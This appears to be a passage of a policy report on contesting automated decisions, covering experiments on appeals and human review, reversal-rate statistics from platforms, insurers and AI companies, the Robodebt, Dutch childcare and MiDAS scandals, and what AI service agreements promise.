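Whether people agreed with the decision mattered more than who made it. Each step up in agreement added 1.87 points, slightly more than the gap between experts and algorithms. Pan's team deliberately chose divisive posts, so agreement may matter less in routine cases. Still, the result suggests that a good procedure has limited power to make people accept a decision they think is wrong. About half of participants (51%) picked algorithms as the most impartial of the four processes, but only 30% picked them as the most trustworthy.

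### What happens when the system errs more often

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested whether people value appeals because they show respect or because they correct errors. They showed 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems each and asked them to choose one system from each pair. For example, one system might let the AI decide alone and wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, while the other might leave the decision to a human and wrongly reject 30%. The systems also differed in whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, an appeal to a human after rejection, and an independent audit for bias. Each feature was randomized independently, so the researchers could measure its average effect on people's choices.

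| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that applicants choose it (percentage points) | Change in that effect when wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 | not applicable |
| A human decides, with AI suggestions or screening | 27.2 | −4.6 |
| Appeal to a human after rejection | 15.6 | +0.1 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 | +0.5 |
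| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 |

Applicants valued having a human in charge about as much as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They valued an appeal a little over half as much, and this hardly changed as the system got worse.

An ordinary statistical test could not establish that last point, because a small or noisy study may fail to detect a real change. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they published the largest change they would regard as negligible, 5 percentage points in either direction. They then tested separately whether the data could rule out a larger rise and a larger fall. A feature passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval for the appeal ran from −2.0 to +2.2, so the appeal passed and would also have passed with a limit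 of 3 points. The option of a human evaluation from the start also passed at both limits, and the bias audit passed at 5.

The value of human involvement did not rise consistently with the system's error rate, although it should have if that value came from correcting errors. Human involvement was worth 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If anything, its value fell, but another standard statistical model showed no significant change, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the decline.

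The results also allow a rough estimate of how much the value of an appeal should have risen with the error rate. Each percentage point off the error rate raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 1.4 points. If applicants expected appeals to correct half of all wrongful rejections, an appeal should have added about 7 points to that chance at a 10% error rate and 21 at a 30% rate, a rise of 14 points. The top of the confidence interval was a rise of 2.2 points, which fits only if applicants expected appeals to correct no more than about 8% of wrongful rejections. But an appeal that weak should have added only 1 to 3 points, far below the observed 15.6. Most of its value to applicants must have come from something other than correcting wrongful rejections.

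A comparison between the two kinds of human involvement supports the same conclusion. Applicants preferred a human who decides after seeing the AI's suggestions to one who sees only the applicants the AI has let through. Only the first can accept somebody the AI would reject, so the preference should have grown with the error rate, but it stayed at about 3 points.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the error-correction account, but weaker evidence for the respect account. Wang's team acknowledges that applicants may have less faith in appeals when a system makes many mistakes, which would cancel out the greater need for them. Applicants may also assume that an employer who offers an appeal has a better system than the stated error rate suggests. They could want an appeal at any error rate because they hope to persuade the reviewer. And people comparing two lists of features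 may count each good feature in a system's favour without considering how the features interact. Dropping respondents who rushed barely changed the main effects, but careful respondents could also use this shortcut.

The choices were also hypothetical, and respondents could not turn down both systems. The appeal cost nothing and took no time, whereas real appeals involve delay, effort and an uncertain result. Respondents were not told how often appeals succeeded. Since the lowest error rate tested was 10%, the experiment cannot show whether people would still want an appeal against a system that was almost never wrong.

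Applicants in the experiment placed a low value on bias audits and would probably prefer the European Union's approach to New York City's. New York City requires employers who use certain hiring tools to commission a bias audit and to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but it does not require employers to provide that alternative. The European Union's data protection law gives people a qualified right to obtain human intervention and to contest a fully automated decision. Audits are still useful because they can reveal a pattern of discrimination that no single applicant could see, and they cover people who never appeal.

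### Why the results conflict

Human involvement had a very large effect on the job seekers and none on the people who read about Kim. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their respondents had to choose between systems instead of rating one, and because the human in their experiment made the decision instead of supervising it.

Asking participants to choose between systems may strongly affect the results, because people notice a missing feature more when they can see another system that has it. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosanna Nagtegaal on managerial decisions about public employees. For complex tasks, people preferred a human working with an algorithm when they compared the options side by side, but not when each person saw only one option. Benefit claimants see only one system, so the large effects in the hiring experiment may overstate how much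 an appeal or a human officer would change their view of the agency.

The results on appeals are harder to reconcile. Perhaps an appeal looks more valuable to a bystander than to the person who has just lost. Yurrita's 2023 study told the story about Kim in the third person so that participants' feelings about the outcome would not overwhelm their other judgments, while Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios studied users contesting decisions that had gone against them. But older research on human decisions found that a fair procedure matters most to people with bad outcomes, which suggests that an appeal should matter more to the person who lost.

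Another explanation is that the effect of an appeal depends on what people object to. A loan applicant may accept that banks should turn down bad risks but think that this bank has misjudged her. An appeal suits that complaint well. Many Facebook users reject the rules or the company's right to enforce them, and an appeal to the same company may not help them. A benefits office will meet both kinds of objection, since some claimants want an error corrected, such as a miscount of their children, and others want a different system because they think no machine should judge their back pain.

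### Whether human review improves decisions

None of these experiments measured whether a reviewer corrected anything. Research on accuracy is less favorable to human review. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts appreciably. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) that human involvement made people more likely to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate.

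Reviewers can also fail by deferring to the recommendation they are supposed to check, a problem for which Wang and colleagues cite Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). An officer who always agrees with the system does no damage, but the agency pays for reviews that never change a decision.

Whether an active reviewer helps depends partly on how accurate the system already is. Suppose an officer reviews refusals and reverses 50% of the wrong ones and 4% of the correct ones. If a share e of the refusals are wrong, the review reduces the total number of errors only when 0.5 × e is greater than 0.04 × (1 − e), which means e must be above about 7.4%. Below that level, the officer adds more errors than she removes, because so many of the refusals she reviews are correct.

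The table starts from 1,000 refusals. In the last row, the officer sees only appealed refusals, on the assumption that 60% of wrongly refused claimants appeal and 10% of the others do.

| What the officer reviews | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal, 20% of them wrong | 200 | 100 | 32 | 132 |
| Every refusal, 10% of them wrong | 100 | 50 | 36 | 86 |
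| Every refusal, 5% of them wrong | 50 | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| Only the 125 appeals, 5% of all refusals wrong | 50 | 15 | 4 | 39 |

With these invented figures, the officer makes a fairly accurate system worse if she reviews every decision, but improves it if she hears only appeals. Claimants know their own circumstances and have already identified many of the mistakes, so 24% of the decisions she sees on appeal are wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions. Real appeal rates may be quite different, and the advantage disappears if wrongly refused people are no more likely to appeal than anyone else.

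Counting every error equally may also be a mistake. In the third row, the officer corrects 25 wrongful refusals but wrongly pays 38 people who don't qualify. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a wrongful payment would still want her to review everything.

Another advantage of appeals over routine oversight is that they can bring in new information. If the system refused a claim because a document was missing, a second officer with the same file will probably refuse it too, but a claimant who can send the document will get the decision changed. If the system misread a document, having someone else review the same file may be enough. Kim's two kinds of appeal correspond roughly to these two remedies, and participants rated them about equally fair. In practice, one might correct far more errors than the other, depending on why the system fails.

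The evidence on accuracy is still limited. Neither the forecasting experiment nor Sele and Chugunova's tested trained officers hearing appeals, who know the rules, have the claimant's evidence and may have to give reasons. Such officers might be considerably more accurate than volunteers in an experiment, but they might also be busier and more inclined to agree with the system.

### Perceived fairness and warranted trust

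People can rate a procedure as fair or legitimate without any evidence that it works. Pan's experiment shows this unusually clearly, because the researchers picked each outcome at random and revealed only at the end that the decisions weren't real. Participants gave the experts higher scores than the algorithm, even though the experts' decisions were no better. They may have relied on a sensible belief that experts usually know more, but their scores are not evidence that a real panel would decide well.

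The hiring experiment comes closer to Jacovi and colleagues' proposed test of warranted trust, which is to change a system's quality and see whether trust changes too. Applicants strongly preferred systems with fewer wrongful rejections, so their choices did depend on quality when they knew it. Real applicants rarely know an employer's error rate. They are more likely to know whether they can appeal, so an employer could gain their trust by offering appeals without reducing its errors.

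On average, offering an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by 11 percentage points. Wang and colleagues caution that the effects are not exact rates of exchange, but as an illustration, a system that wrongly rejected 21% of qualified applicants and offered an appeal would be roughly as attractive as one that wrongly rejected 10% and offered none. Qualified applicants would do equally well under both only if appeals overturned more than half of all wrongful rejections, including those of people who never appeal. An employer whose appeals overturned one in ten would gain just as much acceptance, probably at much lower cost than building a more accurate system.

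People may also be willing to use a system they have doubts about. On five-point scales, the job seekers averaged 3.24 for their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring, but only 2.85 for whether employers have the right to decide this way. About 8% doubted that right but intended to apply anyway, presumably because they needed a job.

If claimants value being heard for its own sake, the agency has a reason to hear them even when its system is accurate. But respect and reliability are separate benefits, and claimants can observe respect far more easily than reliability.

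## Records of appeals against automated decisions

Social media platforms, American health insurers and the AI company Anthropic publish counts of how often reviewers change a decision on appeal. Some of the reversal rates are above 80%. A high rate could mean that the appeals process works well, that the original decisions were poor, or both.

### The steps of an appeal

Suppose the benefits agency's AI system misreads a bank statement, records a claimant's savings as £18,000 instead of £1,800, and refuses her claim. To get the money, she first has to find out that the agency has refused her, that she can challenge the refusal, and how to do it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that American states using algorithms often failed to give people this notice. They also cite Sarah Myers West's survey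 of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had tried to appeal a platform's decision. Many of those 230 had trouble appealing, often because they could find no instructions, and some complained that they never got an answer.

The claimant also needs grounds for thinking the decision is wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two standards for the information she has. The triggering standard requires enough to show a serious possibility of error, which starts a review, and the overturn standard requires enough to reverse the decision. A refusal letter that mentions savings of £18,000 lets her meet the first standard, because she knows the figure is wrong. To meet the second, she might need to send the bank statement again. If an agency requires proof before it will open a claimant's file, it turns away people whose best evidence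 is in that file.

Many researchers want automated systems to give grounds for their decisions through counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the result. The agency might tell the claimant that it would have approved her if her savings had been below £16,000, which would point her to the mistake. But the system might also have approved her if her rent had been higher, and a letter that mentioned only the rent would be true but wouldn't help her find the mistake. Huang and Grote point out that people contesting a decision are in an adversarial position, so an organisation may prefer to give the explanation least likely to cause trouble.

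Discrimination is even harder to detect with counterfactuals. In Huang and Grote's example, a hiring model rejects an applicant it might have selected for interview if the applicant had been a white man, although changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. Checking every combination of changes to two characteristics takes three comparisons, and checking ten characteristics takes 1,023. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own choice. They also think counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data. To help a claimant spot a misread bank statement, the agency would do better to show her every fact it has recorded about her.

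The next step is the review, where the reviewer needs to see what was missed in the first decision. Facebook once removed a comment containing a cartoon in which a Turkish flag faces two buttons, one denying the Armenian genocide and the other justifying it. Meta's Oversight Board restored the comment because most of its members read it as condemning the denial. Meta then began letting users add context when they appeal, according to its *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025). Facebook and Instagram received more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024, or about 180 a minute, so few can have received a long review.

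If the claimant wins, the agency has to provide a remedy by paying the arrears and correcting the savings figure everywhere it is stored. The last step is feedback. The reviewer tells whoever runs the system what went wrong, and they look for other people whose statements the system misread. This step does the most to make the system more reliable, but the claimant has no personal reason to insist on it once she has her money.

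### Legal rights to contest a decision

European law gives people the most explicit rights to challenge automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract to make such decisions, the people affected can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance on the regulation suggests that the organisation must review the decision internally, but does not specify how.

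Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision may fall outside the rule if an officer approves whatever the system recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a human makes with the help of AI. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but no right to a new decision. The article was due to apply from August 2026. However, it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems. The GDPR therefore gives claimants in late 2026 a firmer basis for a challenge.

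The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives social media users two ways to challenge a platform's decision. Under Article 20, they can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) includes a question to the Commission, submitted in January, about how it enforces that ban. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

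These rules only partly cover AI chatbots. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, not search engines, and concern restrictions on users' content and accounts, so they create no right to appeal a chatbot's wrong answer.

None of these four articles requires an organisation that loses an appeal to look for other people with the same problem.

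### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

An appeals process can have a high reversal rate and still leave most wrong decisions uncorrected. Suppose the benefits agency refuses 100,000 claims, and 10,000 of the refusals are wrong. A thousand people appeal and 800 win, so the reversal rate is 80%. The appeals have corrected at most 800 of the 10,000 wrong refusals, or 8%. The true share is lower if the reviewers also reversed some correct refusals.

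The agency's managers would see only the appeals. Each of the four agencies in the table would report 100,000 refusals, 1,000 appeals and 800 reversals to its managers. The table assumes that reviewers are always right.

| Wrong refusals | Error rate among refusals | Reversal rate | Share of wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.8% | 80% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 80% | 1.6% |
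| 99,800 | 99.8% | 80% | 0.8% |

The reversal rate is a poor guide to the error rate because people choose whether to appeal. In the second row, 8% of the wrongly refused claimants appealed, compared with 0.2% of the others. If both groups had appealed at the same rate, the reversal rate would have been 10%, the same as the error rate.

The reversal rate can also fall when an agency corrects more of its errors. Suppose the agency in the second row simplifies its appeal form and receives 10,000 appeals, half of them from people it had wrongly refused. The reversal rate falls from 80% to 50%, but the share of wrong refusals that the agency corrects rises from 8% to 50%. A manager whose bonus depended on a high reversal rate would have a reason to keep the complicated form, and one whose bonus depended on a low rate could tell reviewers to grant fewer appeals.

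Appeal records are still useful. If the reviewers are competent, the system made at least as many mistakes as they reversed, and their reasons may show where it fails. Estimating the error rate, though, requires rechecking refusals that nobody appealed.

### Content moderation in the European Union

Social media platforms handle by far the most appeals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest services' reports for the second half of 2025. Of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, 39.1% led the services to reverse their decision in full or in part. These totals combine decisions made by software and by people.

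The differences in reversal rates between services suggest that the rate measures something other than error, although Maynard treats it as the nearest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions its users contested, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube's original decisions are unlikely to be ten times as accurate as SHEIN's. A shop that removes a listing until the seller sends a missing document will routinely reverse many of its decisions. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints in those six months, which may discourage some users with good cases as well as those with bad ones.

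Very few disputes go beyond the platforms' own reviews. Maynard counts 14,989 submissions to out-of-court bodies in the same half-year, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. The outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided. Many of those rulings may not have been judgments on the merits, so the figure may overstate how often the platforms' own reviews were wrong.

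Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre, an out-of-court body in Dublin, asks the platform for the disputed content and may rule for the user by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. Defaults made up 72% of the decisions. Including defaults, the centre ruled against platforms 88% of the time, compared with 59% in the roughly 2,900 cases where it could see the content.

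People who had lost their accounts got the least from the process. More than 5,000 of their disputes were eligible, but the centre received enough material to review fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. Most of the others ended, or will end, in a default ruling in the user's favour, which the platform may ignore. Counting these rulings as successes therefore overstates how well users did. The centre says it does not get consistent information about what platforms do after a ruling, and many frustrated users write to it every week.

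The centre's newest figures cover October 2025 to September 2026, overlapping the earlier report by six months. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that disputes rose to 43,000, of which more than 19,600 seemed eligible. Reviewers saw the content in nearly 5,000 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 74% of them.

Part of this rise may come from a change in the types of cases. Users also dispute decisions to leave other people's posts online, so overturning a decision often means a post should come down. More than 1,000 of the latest cases concerned suspected scams that platforms had left up, and the centre found violations in 86% of them. Scams cannot explain the whole increase, because the rate for the remaining cases would still be about 71%.

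Out-of-court review could, in principle, make platforms more careful in their initial decisions. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested this idea. Providers made more accurate decisions when users could take disputes to an outside body. This is direct evidence that outside review can change providers' conduct, but the game differed from the current system in two ways. The outside body's rulings were binding, and users paid a fee that the provider reimbursed only if they won, so the provider paid for a dispute only when it had been wrong.

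Under the final law, rulings by outside bodies are not binding, and these bodies may charge users only a nominal fee. All eleven certified bodies are now free to users, because users can choose the body and would avoid one that charged. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026. The platform now pays for each dispute whether its decision was right or wrong, though it can save money by having fewer disputes.

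Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They are not neutral, since they have worked with a group of platforms on the subject. A fee would deter some users with good cases. But their point about incentives is sound, and nobody has yet tested whether the current system makes platforms more accurate.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, finds problems at nearly every step of an appeal. Platforms and outside dispute bodies disagree about which decisions are eligible. There are also problems with how platforms tell users about out-of-court settlement, how they share case files, who pays, and whether platforms carry out the rulings. Are (2025), in *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, interviewed people whose accounts Instagram and TikTok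 had removed, including activists, sex educators and sex workers. They described the platforms' internal appeals as opaque and unfair, and transgender people and sex workers faced particular barriers to getting their accounts back.

### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

About 35 million Americans, most of them over 65, receive publicly funded health cover through private insurance plans called Medicare Advantage plans. The insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

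About 470,000 appeals led to about 380,000 reversals, which was 9% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the other 91% were wrong.

Nobody knows how many of these decisions involved AI. KFF notes that insurers use AI to review requests, but the data they submit to the government do not separate those decisions from others. LeadingAge's *Post Acute Care Medicare Advantage Coalition Statement on OIG Reports*, from a coalition of care providers, says only that insurers' contractors "may deploy" such tools. The figures are therefore evidence about appeals against very large numbers of partly automated decisions, but they cannot show whether AI makes more mistakes than people do.

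KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. These figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so they do not show that the reversal rate fell from the earlier 81%. The law requires insurers to publish percentages but not counts, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

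The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has looked at care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) raises concerns about nursing facilities in particular. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for three types of care, and the last column of the table is calculated from them.

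| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Denials of nursing care were reversed on appeal far more often than the others, but fewer people appealed them, so insurers reversed a similar share of all denials for each type. People refused nursing care may appeal only when they have an overwhelming case, or almost all of those denials may have been wrong and most patients too ill or discouraged to fight them. Winning an appeal does not undo the delay in care caused by the initial denial, which averaged five to six days.

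Insurers may also reverse denials for reasons unrelated to the patient's needs. Some first requests lack a document that the doctor sends later. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, whose disagreement can lower the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals can deny many requests, approve those that patients appeal, and avoid the reviewer. *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, published by Becker's, quotes the insurers' trade association, AHIP, which objects that the reports ignore wide variations in the cost and quality of this care. Those variations may justify checking requests, but they do not explain why insurers reversed their denials in 95% of the nursing appeals.

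Independent review may help patients who appeal even when their cases never reach the reviewer. Appeals succeed less often in Medicaid managed care (47%) and in plans sold through the federal marketplace (43%) than in Medicare Advantage, and in those two markets upheld denials do not go automatically to outside review. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more carefully. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the markets differ in many other ways.

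### Accounts that AI companies ban

AI companies also make decisions about their own users. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the earlier figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversal rate | Share of all bans reversed |
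|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.4% |

The reversal rate more than doubled, while the share of users who appealed hardly changed. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The kinds of accounts it bans may also have changed. Some shift seems likely, because bans jumped from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025.

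The appeal records don't show that Anthropic's decisions are much more accurate than those of American insurers, because patients and account holders appeal under different circumstances. A patient has a doctor to help her and may need the treatment badly. A spammer who loses one of a thousand accounts won't bother to appeal, and a legitimate user may sign up with a competitor instead. Some people who broke the rules will also appeal because they lose nothing by trying, which lowers the reversal rate.

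Comparisons between AI companies are no easier. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company counts some warnings to users as suspensions in its statistics. OpenAI also combines software with human review in its enforcement, according to *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), so its numbers would not isolate mistakes by AI.

A company can correct errors without waiting for appeals. In June 2026, a fault at OpenAI wrongly suspended some users' accounts. OpenAI identified the fault and restored access to those affected as a group. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a log of service problems, records that the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes. Users did not have to prove their cases individually because OpenAI accepted that the suspensions shared a cause. In three well-known public scandals,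 governments took years to accept that people's cases shared a cause.

### Robodebt

The Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt, at full scale from 2016, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Her average income would be A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight of her claim. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

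Appeals revealed the problem early. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard these cases, decided that averaging alone could not establish a debt. He made five such decisions that year. The department did not challenge them in the tribunal's higher division, where a loss would have been public and harder to ignore. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people with debts could not easily learn of them. The department treated each loss as applying only to that person's debt and kept using the method.

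A different kind of case ended the scheme. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid supported two women who sued in the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton sued, the government reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato's case continued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. Shortly before that, it had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. In 2023 a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

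The tribunal did its job for each appellant. Claimants had notice, grounds, a competent reviewer and a remedy, but the department did not act on what the tribunal's decisions implied for people who had not appealed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Appeals achieved even less in the Netherlands. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of families as having abused childcare allowances. It also read the law as all or nothing, so a family that could not document a few hundred euros of its own contribution to childcare might have to repay the whole year's allowance, often many thousands of euros.

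Parents could object and go to court, but for years they usually lost on this point because the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's interpretation. Parents also struggled to find out what they had done wrong because the authority gave them and the courts incomplete files.

From 2013 the authority also selected applications for checking using a risk-scoring model that learned from past cases. One of the model's factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International, the staff who checked the selected applications did not know why the model had picked each one. The Dutch data protection regulator later found the authority's use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory.

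The scandal came to light largely through people outside the appeals system. A lawyer noticed that many clients of one childminding agency had lost their allowances. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these families in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept asking for documents. The court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

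### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and could decide without human involvement that someone had committed fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. The agency could demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the supposed overpayment, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

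This appeals system failed mainly at the first step. MiDAS often sent its questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If they did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud. They had 30 days to appeal, but they might not know about the decision, and some claimants learned of it only when the state took their money. Claimants who found a lawyer and reached a hearing often won, though each win cancelled only one finding.

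Claimants and a trade union sued the agency in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. It then rechecked all of those findings, including the ones nobody had appealed, which neither Australia's tribunal nor the Dutch courts could do. Of about 22,400 findings, 93% were wrong. Human involvement had helped, but a little under half of the findings in which a member of staff had played some part were still wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a further lawsuit.

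### Faults that anyone could have checked

None of these scandals depended on an opaque neural network. Robodebt averaged incomes, a calculation anyone can check by hand. The Dutch repayment rule was an interpretation of a statute, and MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules. The Dutch risk model was more complicated, but it affected whom the authority investigated, not how much they had to repay. Even if an engineer had proved that Robodebt's software averaged incomes exactly as specified, the debts based on that averaging would still have lacked a lawful basis.

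Being able to inspect a system protects people only if someone with the power to stop it has to act on the findings. Carney understood the fault in Robodebt more than two and a half years before the government abandoned the scheme, but he could decide only the cases in front of him.

A large AI model would make this harder. Amato's lawyers could show a judge a formula and explain why it was wrong for everyone. The claimant whose savings the benefits agency misread has no formula to challenge, and her lawyer can't tell from her case alone whether the system misreads one statement in a million or one in ten. Her lawyer would have to compare thousands of refusals to find out, and only the agency has them. The agency's own rules could require it to sort the appeals it loses by cause, publish the totals, and suspend the system for similar claims when the same fault keeps appearing.

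## What AI contracts, warranties and insurance promise

A claimant who wins her appeal gets her money, but the company that built the system loses nothing unless a contract or law makes it pay. In the laboratory markets, requiring sellers to deliver a working treatment helped buyers more than any other safeguard. The main AI providers make no such commitment in their published terms. They promise that the model will respond, and sometimes how fast, but customers bear the cost of wrong answers.

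### What the service agreements measure

Google's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026, promises that Gemini models will be available 99.5% of the time each month, or 95% for some models. In a 30-day month, 99.5% allows 3.6 hours of downtime. Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests fail with a server error for at least five minutes in a row, so a wrong answer returned without a server error counts as a success. A service that failed 4% of requests all month would have no downtime, and neither would one that stopped completely for four minutes every hour.

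If Google misses the target, it owes a credit of 10% to 50% of the month's bill for that service. The customer has to ask for the credit within 30 days and send log files that show the failure.

Microsoft (2025) averages the error rate over every minute of the month, so short outages count. It credits 10% of the monthly fee if uptime falls below 99.9%, and 25% if it falls below 99%. These credits are the customer's only remedy for poor performance or availability, and Microsoft does not cover lost revenue.

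Providers also make some promises about speed, measured in tokens (short pieces of text) per second, but mostly for older models. Google's speed target covers only the Gemini 2.5 family. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists 99.9% uptime for every model, but gives speed targets only for GPT-5.6 and earlier, not for the GPT-6 family. Customers may get a credit for a missed speed target only under "eligible Enterprise agreements", according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes standard availability as "best-effort". The company no longer sells its tier with a 99.5% uptime target, which never covered its newest models.

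These differences matter because outages are common. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was available to business customers about 99.05% of the time over 90 days, which means roughly 20 hours of disruption. A month at that level would earn a Google customer a 10% credit, but Anthropic's standard tier has no published target for customers to enforce.

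### What a credit is worth

Suppose the benefits agency pays £5,000 a month, on Microsoft's terms, for the model behind its screening system. Whenever the model is down, 60 officers who each cost £30 an hour have nothing to do. The table compares the loss from four events in a 30-day month with the credit the agency could claim.

| Event | Loss | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 40-minute outage | £1,200 | £0 |
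| 6-hour outage | £10,800 | £500 |
| 8-hour outage | £14,400 | £1,250 |
| No outage, but the system misreads bank statements and wrongly refuses 300 people £600 each | £180,000 | £0 |

The credit covers less than a tenth of the loss from even the longest outage. The most harmful event brings no credit, because the system responded to every request.

*The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans*, by Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates for buyers, describes 12 to 18 contract reviews in 2024 and 2025. Buyers spent most of their negotiating time on the uptime figure, but every incident that did measurable damage involved slow answers from a service that was still running. The consultancy sells advice on this subject, but its finding fits what the agreements measure.

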